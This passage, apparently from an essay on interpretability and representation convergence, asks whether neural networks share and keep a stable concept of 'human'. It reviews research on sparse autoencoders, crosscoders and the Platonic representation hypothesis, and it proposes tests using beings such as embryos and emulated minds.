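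A researcher could train a simple classifier on a network's internal activity using pictures of people whose heads are out of view, then test the classifier on heads alone. The classifier should have a good chance of success if the network has one feature that responds to both, but it will probably fail if the network represents heads and bodies separately, even if the network names every picture correctly. This test is close to the redundancy condition for a natural latent, which requires that the latent can be worked out from each part alone.

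Large modern networks are less likely to make mistakes as crude as the one with the bubbles. Many of them learn from millions of pictures by many photographers and have to distinguish a thousand or more categories, so a shortcut that works only for one camera or laboratory soon fails. Networks can also mark which pixels belong to a person, which they couldn't do if they had learned only the typical background.

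But variety in the training data only removes cues that don't always occur with people. Red clothing is one such cue, because many people wear other colours. Variety can't remove a human genome or human ancestry as cues, because every person has both, and even a dataset a thousand times larger would contain no exceptions.

### Typical people and unusual ones

A learner can also have roughly the right category but the wrong idea of its typical member. For example, in web text, "person" is more closely associated with men than with women.

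An error about the typical member of a category sometimes seems to affect the category's boundary too. In June 2015, Google's Photos app labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google didn't explain why. One possibility is that the training pictures contained too few dark-skinned faces, so the network learned too narrow a range of human appearance. Another is that training penalized all mistakes equally, so calling a person a gorilla counted no more than confusing two breeds of dog. A network trained this way may output the animal label whenever it is slightly more probable.

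These explanations call for different remedies. If the range of examples is too narrow, more varied pictures would help. If the problem is that training treats all mistakes as equally bad, the designers have to decide which are worse, and they can't learn that from photographs. They have to decide this even for people whose humanity nobody seriously disputes.

### A test on disputed cases

None of these findings shows how a language model would classify an embryo, an extinct relative of our species or an emulated mind. Researchers could test this by describing beings to the model that combine human traits in unusual ways. Three traits illustrate the method: a human genome, a human form, and a human mind, meaning the memories, feelings and reasoning typical of a person. Speech alone wouldn't be a good substitute for a human mind, since present-day chatbots can hold a conversation. Each trait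 can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations.

| Being | Human genome | Human form | Human mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient whose cortex has died | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living human brain in a tank, able to communicate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Early embryo | Yes | No | No |
| Lifelike robot that runs an emulated mind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shop mannequin | No | Yes | No |
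| Emulated mind with no body | No | No | Yes |
| Houseplant | No | No | No |

If a model is shown only ordinary adults and houseplants, we can't tell whether it identifies humans by genome, form or mind, because all three rules give the same answers. In the full table, any two of these rules give different answers for four of the eight beings. Testing the model on Neanderthals and other extinct relatives could then show how its answers change as a being's genome and form gradually become less like ours.

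Suppose a researcher writes 50 different descriptions for each combination, or 400 in all, and asks the model whether each being is human. To measure the effect of a human genome, she compares the share of "yes" answers for the 200 beings that have one with the share for the 200 that don't. If the answers are independent, the difference between these shares estimates the effect to within about 10 percentage points. If the model's answers depended only on genome, the difference would be 100 points for genome and zero for form and mind.

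The model might also combine traits. If it classified a being as human whenever the being had at least two of the three, it would do so for three-quarters of the beings with a human genome and a quarter of those without. Genome, form and mind would each have an effect of 50 percentage points. The researcher would have to look at all eight combinations separately to recognise the rule.

A model's answers about embryos are hard to interpret because its training data contains many arguments about them, and it may be repeating the most common view. The descriptions should therefore avoid familiar names and stock phrases where possible. For example, one could describe the embryo by its cells and origin, without using the word "embryo", and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model is responding at least partly to the word.

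A model's answer can also depend on what the question is for. A model might say that an emulated mind isn't human, but count it when asked how many lives would be lost if a building burned down with three office workers and the computer running the emulation inside. The same model might leave it out when planning how much food the building needs, which would be reasonable under any definition of "human". A researcher should therefore test the same eight beings in several kinds of decision, such as whom to rescue, whose permission to ask and whom to count in a census.

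Finally, the researcher could test whether a feature labelled “person” affects these decisions. She could record how strongly each description activates it, then raise or lower its activity and rerun the decisions. If suppressing the feature changed whom the model described as human but not whom it chose to rescue, the rescue decisions would have to depend on something else in the network. A builder who had tied the AI's goal to that feature because of its label would have picked the wrong feature.

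## Do different systems form the same concept?

Even if a “person” feature controls one network's decisions, another network might have nothing that corresponds to it. We can't find out by comparing the two networks' numbers directly. Training starts from random values, so two networks that learn the same thing usually store it in different places. Their lists of numbers may also differ in length.

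Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that very different kinds of neural networks are converging on the same way of representing the world. Much of the later work tests this proposal, and the results depend heavily on how researchers compare the networks.

### How to compare two networks

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a network computes for one input, such as a picture or a sentence. We can think of it as a point in a space where similar inputs are usually close together. The coordinates mean nothing outside their own network, but researchers can still compare networks by checking whether the same inputs are close together in each.

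Huh and colleagues used a measure called *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs. For each input, she lists the ten others closest to it in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. An average of four out of ten gives a score of 0.4. To compare a vision network with a language network, she gives the vision network pictures and the language network their captions.

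The researcher could instead match features one at a time. Huh and colleagues mention "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks. Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison with cleaner features. She trains one autoencoder on both networks' activity, so that a single list of features must account for both. A feature that helps rebuild both networks' activity may be a shared concept.

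Correlating features across networks is the most direct way to look for a shared concept of "person", but it can miss a difference at the concept's boundary. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 test pictures show people and another 10 show wax figures. If one network's feature responds only to the people and the other's responds to the wax figures as well, the correlation between the two features is still 0.998.

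Researchers can also compare two networks by translating between them. If a simple function can turn one network's embeddings into ones the other can use, the two must arrange their inputs in similar ways. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. This is a slight reason to doubt that different networks share the concept “human”, because early layers mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, and a network needs its later layers to recognise whole objects.

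### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world. Huh and colleagues argue that as networks get better at modelling either one, they come closer to a shared statistical model of that world. Wentworth's claim that learners converge on the same abstractions is similar, but it concerns individual concepts rather than the arrangement of all a network's embeddings.

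Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different designs and training data. Those that could solve more of a standard set of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision networks with language networks, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language networks that were better at predicting text matched the vision networks more closely in which items they represented as similar, although they had not been trained on pictures.

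However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pictures, so the networks clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

We can learn little about “human” from the score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures show people, and two networks both group those 300 together, far from everything else. Within that group, one network arranges the pictures by pose and the other by occupation, and these arrangements are unrelated. Each picture's ten nearest neighbours then come from the same 299 pictures in both networks, but on average only 10/299 of them, or about 3%, match. The networks therefore score about 0.03 on these pictures, even though both completely separate the pictures of people from the rest.

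### Larger collections of pictures

In a small collection, two networks may match an item to the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a car in *Back into Plato's Cave*. If the collection contains only one other car, a vision network and a language network will probably both match the photograph to that car. With millions of pictures, the vision network may match it to a car photographed from the same angle, while the language network matches it to a caption about the same model of car.

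Koepke and colleagues compared one vision network with one language network on increasingly large collections of pictures. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve or thirteen pictures. This is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks remained about as similar on large collections as on small ones.

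The overlap between vision and language also stayed stable when the neighbour lists grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1% of it. The invented example shows why this fits agreement on broad categories. If 4.5 million of 15 million pictures show people, lists of the ten nearest neighbours from two unrelated arrangements of those pictures will overlap by only about two in a million. But if each list covers the nearest 150,000 pictures, the overlap is 150,000/4,500,000, or about 3%, as it was for the small collection.

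Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the contents of each category differently. "Person" is presumably broad enough to be shared. This is some evidence that very different learners will have a category for people, but two networks could share that category and still classify a robot that runs an emulated mind differently.

### Correcting the scores for chance

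Researchers also disagree about whether the networks' overall arrangements are becoming more similar. They often measure this with *centred kernel alignment*, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including inputs that are far apart.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this measure favours large networks. When embeddings are long lists of numbers and there are few test inputs, even two unrelated networks seem somewhat similar. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, and the highest of that many can be large by chance alone.

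To correct for this, they match each picture with a random caption, recalculate the final score in the same way, and repeat this many times. They count the real score only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. The correction lowered the correlation between a language network's ability and its overall similarity to vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker “Aristotelian” hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

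Later work has questioned this in two ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) presents evidence that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. It compares networks' *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the points in a space with the shortest possible total length of links. Networks with more capacity generally had more links in common, even after correction for chance.

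But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every such tree includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In the networks they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so most of the apparent global agreement was local.

Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can penalise some networks too much, because the best score among many shuffled comparisons rises with the number of independent directions in which a network's embeddings vary. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

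The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on “human”, because the distances between representations don't determine where a category ends. Two networks with quite different distances between people, animals and machines could still draw the same boundary around people, and two with nearly identical distances could draw different ones. All these scores are also averages over a test collection, and none of them isolates the boundary of a single concept.

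### Translating embeddings without paired data

A translation can be more informative than an average score because a researcher can examine individual cases. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator that learns without being given two networks' embeddings of the same text. For each pair of networks, they trained it on a million short passages embedded by one network and a million different passages embedded by the other.

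The translator converts both kinds of embedding into a shared space, and from there into either network's space. During training, a second program classifies embeddings as translated or real, and the translator is adjusted to make the two harder to tell apart. The translator is also trained so that translating an embedding to the other space and back returns roughly the original, and so that texts whose embeddings are close together stay close after translation.

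Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether each translation was closest to the other network's embedding of the same passage, out of 8,192 candidates. Across 20 combinations of source and target network, it was closest between 82% and 100% of the time. The translator had no paired examples, so it must have relied on structure that the networks' embeddings share.

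The results were much less consistent on other kinds of text. One combination found the right match for 84% of passages from the original source, 53% of tweets and 1% of hospital patient records. The patient records are all about people, so telling them apart requires fine detail about individuals. Two other combinations matched every patient record correctly.

This failure did not show up in the average *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. For that combination, it was 0.83 on the original source, 0.80 on tweets and 0.82 on patient records. A simpler matching method also scored 0.83 on the original source, even though it ranked the correct passage 3,888th out of 8,192 on average, hardly better than chance. Average similarity can therefore be high even when a method almost completely fails to identify individual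 cases.

A similar translator could directly test whether two networks share the concept “human”. A researcher could train a classifier to recognise descriptions of humans from the first network's embeddings, using only ordinary people and obvious non-humans as examples. She could then translate the second network's embeddings of descriptions of embryos and emulated minds into the first network's space and apply the classifier to them. If a classifier trained on the same examples in the second network's own embeddings gave the same labels, that would be evidence that the networks extend the concept in the same way.

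The translator could mislead her, though. Its training rewards output that looks like ordinary embeddings from the other network, so it might turn a description of an unfamiliar being into one of a more familiar being. She would need to check that it preserved the unusual traits.

### Comparing models with people

Two machines could share a concept that no person has, so researchers also compare models with people. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses 4.7 million judgements from a language model and a model that also handles pictures. Each judgement showed which two of three objects the model treated as most alike. The researchers used these judgements to work out 66 dimensions that capture the similarities among 1,854 objects.

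The objects formed clusters much like those in human judgements. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in several areas of the human brain, including the extrastriate body area, which responds strongly to bodies, and the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. Of the headline results, these matches are the most closely related to the concept “human”. They suggest that the models capture some of the same differences between objects as those brain areas do. They don't show that a model has a single dimension for people, because an area that responds most to bodies also responds to other objects to varying degrees.

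According to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, the models that handled pictures as well as text matched people's choices better. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of language models. Models trained only on text captured the features of a concept that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not the features that do.

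Text may be enough for different systems to form broadly similar concepts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), language models inferred concepts from text, and their representations converged towards a shared structure that predicted people's judgements and matched patterns of brain activity.

If these findings extend to “human”, a text-only model might represent what people believe and say better than how they look and move. Its concept of a human could then give more weight to the mind than a vision model's would. This is a guess, because the studies measured similarity across many concepts, not for “human” in particular.

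### Do the models agree because of the world or because of us?

Much of this agreement has a simpler explanation. People decide what to photograph and write about, and engineers decide which of these photographs and texts to train on, so two networks may agree because they learned from the same people's choices. Different types of data don't fully remove this problem. Satellite images and medical scans, for example, come from instruments that people designed and pointed at things they wanted to see.

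The mathematical argument for the Platonic hypothesis makes the objection more precise. Huh and colleagues consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were chosen at random. With enough data, the similarity between its embeddings of observations *a* and *b* approaches their *pointwise mutual information*, apart from a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

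Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If *a* and *b* are independent, the value is zero. If every event has exactly one matching picture and one matching sentence, pictures and sentences have the same probabilities. Networks trained on either will therefore learn the same similarities.

But these probabilities depend on how the data was collected. Suppose a camera in a town has, at a random moment, a 10% chance of seeing a face, a 10% chance of recording speech, and a 5% chance of both. The pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.05/0.01), or about 2.3 bits. People upload videos mainly of one another, so in an online archive the same three figures might be 80%, 70% and 65%, which gives log₂(0.65/0.56), or about 0.2 bits. Many networks trained on the archive could all learn the value 0.2, even though a network trained on random moments would learn 2.3.

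The defenders answer that broader data should reduce this dependence. Huh and colleagues argue that each new task or source of data rules out some representations, because fewer work for many tasks than for a few. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the representation that works best, and to favour simple ones. A network that had to predict both the town and the archive couldn't rely on either set of frequencies. It might do best by representing people separately from the habits of those who film them.

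This answer is reasonable for features that vary between sources, such as how often people are smiling or facing the camera. It helps much less with the disputed cases of "human", because human bodies and human minds occur together in both the town and the archive.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Pictures and sentences don't carry exactly the same information, since no photograph fully conveys “I believe in the freedom of speech”. They found that more detailed captions made language and vision networks more alike, but Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions didn't produce agreement on fine detail. Huh and colleagues also accept that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make systems converge on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

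*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are similar but treats the further claim that they are converging on an underlying reality as unmotivated. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because each embedding also depends on the input researchers choose for the test.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. Suppose a feature responds to people and occasionally to wax figures. It might represent “human” and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent “human or wax figure” and always be right. Finding the same feature in a second network doesn't help us choose between these interpretations. The paper also suggests that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis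 may need to account for how a system uses its representations in tasks.

Training a network on uncaptioned recordings from randomly placed cameras and microphones would be one way to separate the world's influence on the concept from ours. If the network developed a category for people that matched the one in a network trained on human writing, the match would be harder to attribute to shared data. If the categories differed, researchers could add captions or selected photographs one source at a time and see which made the categories more similar.

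### Good predictions without the right concepts

Defenders of convergence expect the need for accurate predictions to push networks towards the real structure of the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicted planetary orbits would learn anything like Isaac Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also explained those patterns and applied to many other problems.

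Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and sun's masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

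The network's force predictions were poor. A search for the formula that best described them found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a quantity calculated from a single mass. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in every sample, so the task was possible.

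Vafa and colleagues also used a simpler world that resembles de Blanc's corridor. An agent moves left, moves right or stays still along a line of five places, and networks learn to predict its next move. Their top predictions were always legal moves. But a network can predict legal moves without representing the agent's exact position, because every move is legal from all three middle places.

To test what the networks had learned, the researchers gave each one small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the agent's place. A network that organised its experience by place should give the same answer for any two histories that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.48, and an LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78. The two networks generalised differently even though both had learned from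 the same kind of data and made only legal predictions.

In the board game Othello, the networks tended to group different positions that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The distinctions it had learned were largely those its original training rewarded.

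Language models could do something similar with people, because predicting present-day text rarely depends on whether body or mind makes a being human.

These experiments are limited evidence about large, general systems, because the networks were fairly small and each learned only one narrow subject. Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they expect specialised systems to find shortcuts. A network's design can also help it learn the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover his law of gravitation.

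Their method could also test whether two models share the concept “human”. A researcher could invent a rule that applies to all humans and nothing else, such as a fictional tax exemption, and teach it to both models from a few ordinary examples. She could then ask each model whether the exemption covers an embryo, a patient whose cortex has died and an emulated mind. Repeating this with many invented rules would show whether each model applies them to a consistent set of beings, and whether the two models' sets match.

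## Does the concept survive further training and scaling?

The tests so far treat each network as finished. An AI that keeps learning could agree with us this year on exactly which beings are human and disagree next year, so we also need to compare a network's concepts before and after further learning.

It is hard to make a large network replace its basic theory of the world, so researchers study milder changes. They train a network for longer, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset), build a larger version, or analyse the same network in more detail. All of these fall short of what happened in de Blanc's corridor, where a new set of places replaced the old one. Longer training usually means more of the same data with the same objective, and a language model's data is text written by people who use the word “human” throughout. Fine-tuning adjusts a network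 that already has most of its concepts. A larger model normally starts again from random values, so comparing it with a smaller one compares two separate learners. A more detailed analysis changes how the researcher measures the network but leaves the network as it was.

These studies would be most informative if a concept failed, because one that disappeared during ordinary training would have little chance of surviving a new physics. Survival would be weaker evidence, since the training might not have been a hard enough test.

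### Broad distinctions come first

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, a pattern called *progressive differentiation*. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why a simple neural network does the same.

Their network has three layers. The input identifies a thing, such as a canary, and the output predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. The connections on either side of the middle layer start out tiny and random, and training adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce the error.

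Suppose such a network learns about an adult, a child, a dog, a horse, a chair, a table, a hammer and a saw. Each has three properties: one shared with everything in its half of the list (all the living things breathe), one shared with its partner (both humans talk) and one unique to it. The strength of a distinction depends on how many properties follow it. In general, one finds the strengths with a *singular value decomposition*, which breaks the table of things and properties into separate patterns, but in a hierarchy this tidy, counting is enough. Starting with the adult, one adds up the properties it shares with each thing on its own side of the distinction (including all three of its own), subtracts those it shares with each thing on the other side, and takes the square root.

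| Distinction | Shared on own side | Shared with other side | Strength | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things or objects | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 0 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Humans or other animals | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Adult or child | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6.9 |

The learning times come from a formula that Saxe and colleagues derived for how much of a distinction the network has learned by time t:

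a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here s is the strength of the distinction, a₀ is the tiny starting value and τ sets the pace of training. Training changes the connections on each side of the middle layer in proportion to the strength of those on the other side. Learning is therefore very slow while both are tiny, then speeds up, and levels off as a(t) approaches s. Learning a distinction takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/a₀), so the network learns strong distinctions sooner. The table gives times in units of τ, for a₀ = 0.001. A network with only one set of connections would learn all three distinctions at nearly the same time.

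The network goes through a stage of making false predictions. When it can distinguish living things from objects but not humans from other animals, its best prediction for “talks” is 0.5, the average over all four living things, so it predicts 0.5 for the dog and the horse too. Once it learns to distinguish humans from other animals, its prediction rises to 1 for the humans and falls to 0 for the animals. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's belief that worms have bones.

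The theory predicts that the distinction between humans and other animals stays at its full strength of 1.73 as the network learns to tell the adult from the child. Each distinction has its own direction in the middle layer, so learning a finer one adds a new direction without changing the broader ones.

However, a researcher who judged the category by how closely its members cluster would think it was dissolving, even though the network distinguishes humans from animals as well as it did before. Before the network separates adult from child, it represents both at the same point, 1.3 units from the dog. Afterwards, the adult is 1.4 units from the child and 1.7 from the dog.

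This result assumes that the things and their properties stay the same throughout training, so it doesn't cover new kinds of being that appear later. The order of learning also depends on the data, and Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which narrower categories are stronger than broad ones because neighbouring categories have opposite properties. Their network is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so by their own account it captures only a little of how people handle concepts.

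A finer description of the world can also add properties, and Saxe and colleagues have a result that bears on this. They consider a category hidden among many unrelated things and properties, and define its *coherence* as

C = SNR × (members × characteristic properties) / √(all things × all properties)

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the probability that a member has one of the characteristic properties and q is the probability that any other thing has a given property. If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With an SNR of 1, a category with 40 members and 40 characteristic properties, among 1,000 things and 1,600 properties, has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it.

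Now suppose that better instruments add 4,800 properties. If none of them follows the category's boundary, its coherence falls to 0.63, and a network trained from scratch on the richer data would not learn it. If 120 of them do, its coherence rises to 2.5. So a more detailed ontology could weaken or strengthen “human”, depending on how many of the new properties follow its boundary. The traits of human cells should strengthen it, since they probably group beings much as faces do. The calculation doesn't show whether a network that had already learned the category would lose it.

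### When one feature becomes several

Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to look for such categories in language models, and must choose in advance how many features the autoencoder can use. When they allow more, a general feature often splits into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a mathematics feature, which may split into features for algebra, geometry and so on. A “person” feature might similarly split into features for patients, politicians and athletes.

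Splitting a feature does little harm if a researcher can find the resulting features and combine them. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. Together, they detected the starting letter much better than either did alone.

Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome effect, which they call *absorption*, where a specific feature replaces a general one for some words. One feature seemed to respond to words that start with S, and it did for most of them, but not for “short”. A separate feature for the word “short” was active instead. When they switched that feature off, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter.

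Chanin and colleagues showed why this happens with a small artificial example. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned a version of the general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many features active. Representing both features separately would take an average of 0.30 active features per input, while absorption takes only 0.25 and reconstructs the data just as well.

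If this happened to “person”, the feature might not activate for surgeons because a “surgeon” feature already encoded that surgeons are people. A safety rule tied to the “person” feature would then leave surgeons out, even though the network still represented them as people. A larger autoencoder wouldn't necessarily help. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in those with more features and fewer active at a time.

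The general category was still in the network's activity, because a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of that activity, recognised that “short” starts with S. None of the autoencoders matched the probes at identifying first letters. But probes can detect information that the network never uses. They also need labels, so whoever trains one for “human” has to decide which beings to label as human.

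### Are there basic units to find?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a complete and unique list of a network's basic concepts, none of which could be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this with eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two for a newer model. The GPT-2 autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 features.

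They first inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the network's activity, it had supplied something the smaller one lacked. Many features did, so the smaller autoencoders' sets of features were incomplete. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase “make sure”, but the version with 768 had nothing similar.

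The larger lists had a different problem. Suppose a set of pictures shows circles, squares and triangles, each in red, green or blue. Six features, one per shape and one per colour, would describe them all, with two active for each picture. With nine features, one per combination such as "blue square", only one would need to be active at a time. Training penalises active features, so a large autoencoder tends to learn the nine combinations. For people, it might learn "elderly farmer" and "young soldier" without having a separate feature for age, occupation or being human.

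To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's pieces and five candidate features, it picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown was far from complete, since the pieces accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the original features.

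Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They don't know whether basic features exist, and they tested only two models and no very large autoencoders.

The network stayed the same while the number of features changed, so a feature that splits or develops gaps as the autoencoder grows is no evidence that the network's concept has changed. The features that improved the smaller autoencoders captured information that was already in the network, but how that information is grouped into features depends heavily on the autoencoder. Finding one clean “person” feature therefore doesn't show that “human” is a basic unit for the network, nor does finding only fragments with a larger autoencoder show that the network lacks the concept.

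### Following features through training

Researchers use *crosscoders*, sparse autoencoders trained on several versions of a network at once, to study a network that changes. A crosscoder has a single list of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each version. If that direction has almost no length in one version, the feature is effectively absent there.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applied this method to two language models, using 32 checkpoints of each, from before training to its end at step 143,000. Most features began to form around step 1,000. In the smaller model, most of the features that formed during training remained in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 onwards, so if the 60% refers to all 32, many features must have lasted almost to the end.

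The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their old directions. After that they rotated slowly and stayed close to where they had been. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2024) also studied this kind of drift, using a series of autoencoders. Drift matters to anyone who wants to tie an AI's goal to a feature, because the goal could stop tracking the concept even if the concept survives. A detector fixed to the old direction picks up only half the signal once the feature has turned by 60 degrees, and none at 90.

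Crosscoders also can't directly show a concept's boundary moving. A crosscoder calculates one activity level for each feature on each input and uses it for every checkpoint, so only the feature's direction and strength can differ between checkpoints. Suppose a network at first represented only people as human and later included lifelike robots. The crosscoder might show this as an unchanged “person” feature and a “robot” feature whose direction moved closer to that of “person”. Someone who checked only whether the “person” feature persisted would miss the change.

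The results closest to “human” come from Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They studied how language models learn to match verbs to their subjects, as in “the student writes” and “the students write”. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's grammar would change without it at three points in training, then expressed each effect as a share of the total. Three features in one model concerned people:

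| Feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| “man” | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| “woman” | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as “students” | 2% | 68% | 30% |

The percentages measure a feature's effect on grammar, so they don't show that the model lost the concept of a man and then recovered it. The model might have represented men throughout without using that feature to choose verbs. The "man" feature also responded to the "man" in "manned aircraft", so it was partly a feature for a string of letters. The plural feature is more interesting because it covers different words for people, but it is still about nouns. The experiment doesn't show whether an embryo or an emulated mind would count as a person for that feature.

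Bayazit and colleagues found that features for particular word fragments tended to appear before more general grammatical ones. This seems to conflict with Saxe and colleagues, whose network learned broad distinctions first. The two results may be compatible, because a fragment such as “man” is simple and extremely common in text, while a category such as “nouns for people” requires the model to connect many words that look nothing alike. Ge and colleagues likewise found that more complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. The theory's broad-first order may therefore apply to things described by their properties but not to words in running text.

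The grammar study also found that some important features faded and new ones appeared after the model's accuracy had levelled off, which happened by 4 billion tokens. An AI could likewise keep giving the same answers about who is human while the features behind those answers changed.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, followed broader topics through 25 checkpoints of a larger model. They trained an autoencoder on the final version, labelled its features, and checked which were active when earlier versions processed the same exam questions. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 steps and more than 99% at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then recovered.

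This design can't reveal concepts that the model permanently lost, because the autoencoder contains only features of the final version. The low early figures may also partly reflect rotation, since an early version could have represented the same topic in a different direction. One feature was labeled “Human Behavior and Decision-Making”, but the label describes a possible exam topic, and we can learn little from it about which beings count as human.

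Sawmya and colleagues also compared models of ten sizes. Those with up to 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) activated fewer than 5% of the labelled features, while a model with 410 million activated about 95%. Each smaller model's activity was first rotated to match the largest model's, so the jump shows when models begin to resemble the largest one. A small model that represented people in a different but useful way would have scored badly.

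### Before and after fine-tuning

Companies usually turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further on conversations. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines how researchers identify the features this training adds. They compare the length of each feature's direction in the two models and score the feature from 0 (only in the original model) to 1 (only in the chatbot). Features between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, and those above 0.9 as unique to the chatbot.

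With the original type of crosscoder, most of the features that seemed unique to the chatbot were doubtful, because the model might have held the same information before chat training. The crosscoder would have represented that information with a combination of other features. For instance, chat training might seem to create a feature for “the user” when the model had already represented the same people through features for “person” and “speaker”.

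The opposite error is also possible. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning changes a model only narrowly, an ordinary crosscoder uses most of its limited activity to represent what the two versions share and tends to miss small differences, including some with large effects on behaviour. The paper's method reserves 20% of the features for what the versions share and 80% for everything else. This may well be a good way to find differences, but it can't measure what proportion of a model's concepts survived, because the designers fixed the split beforehand.

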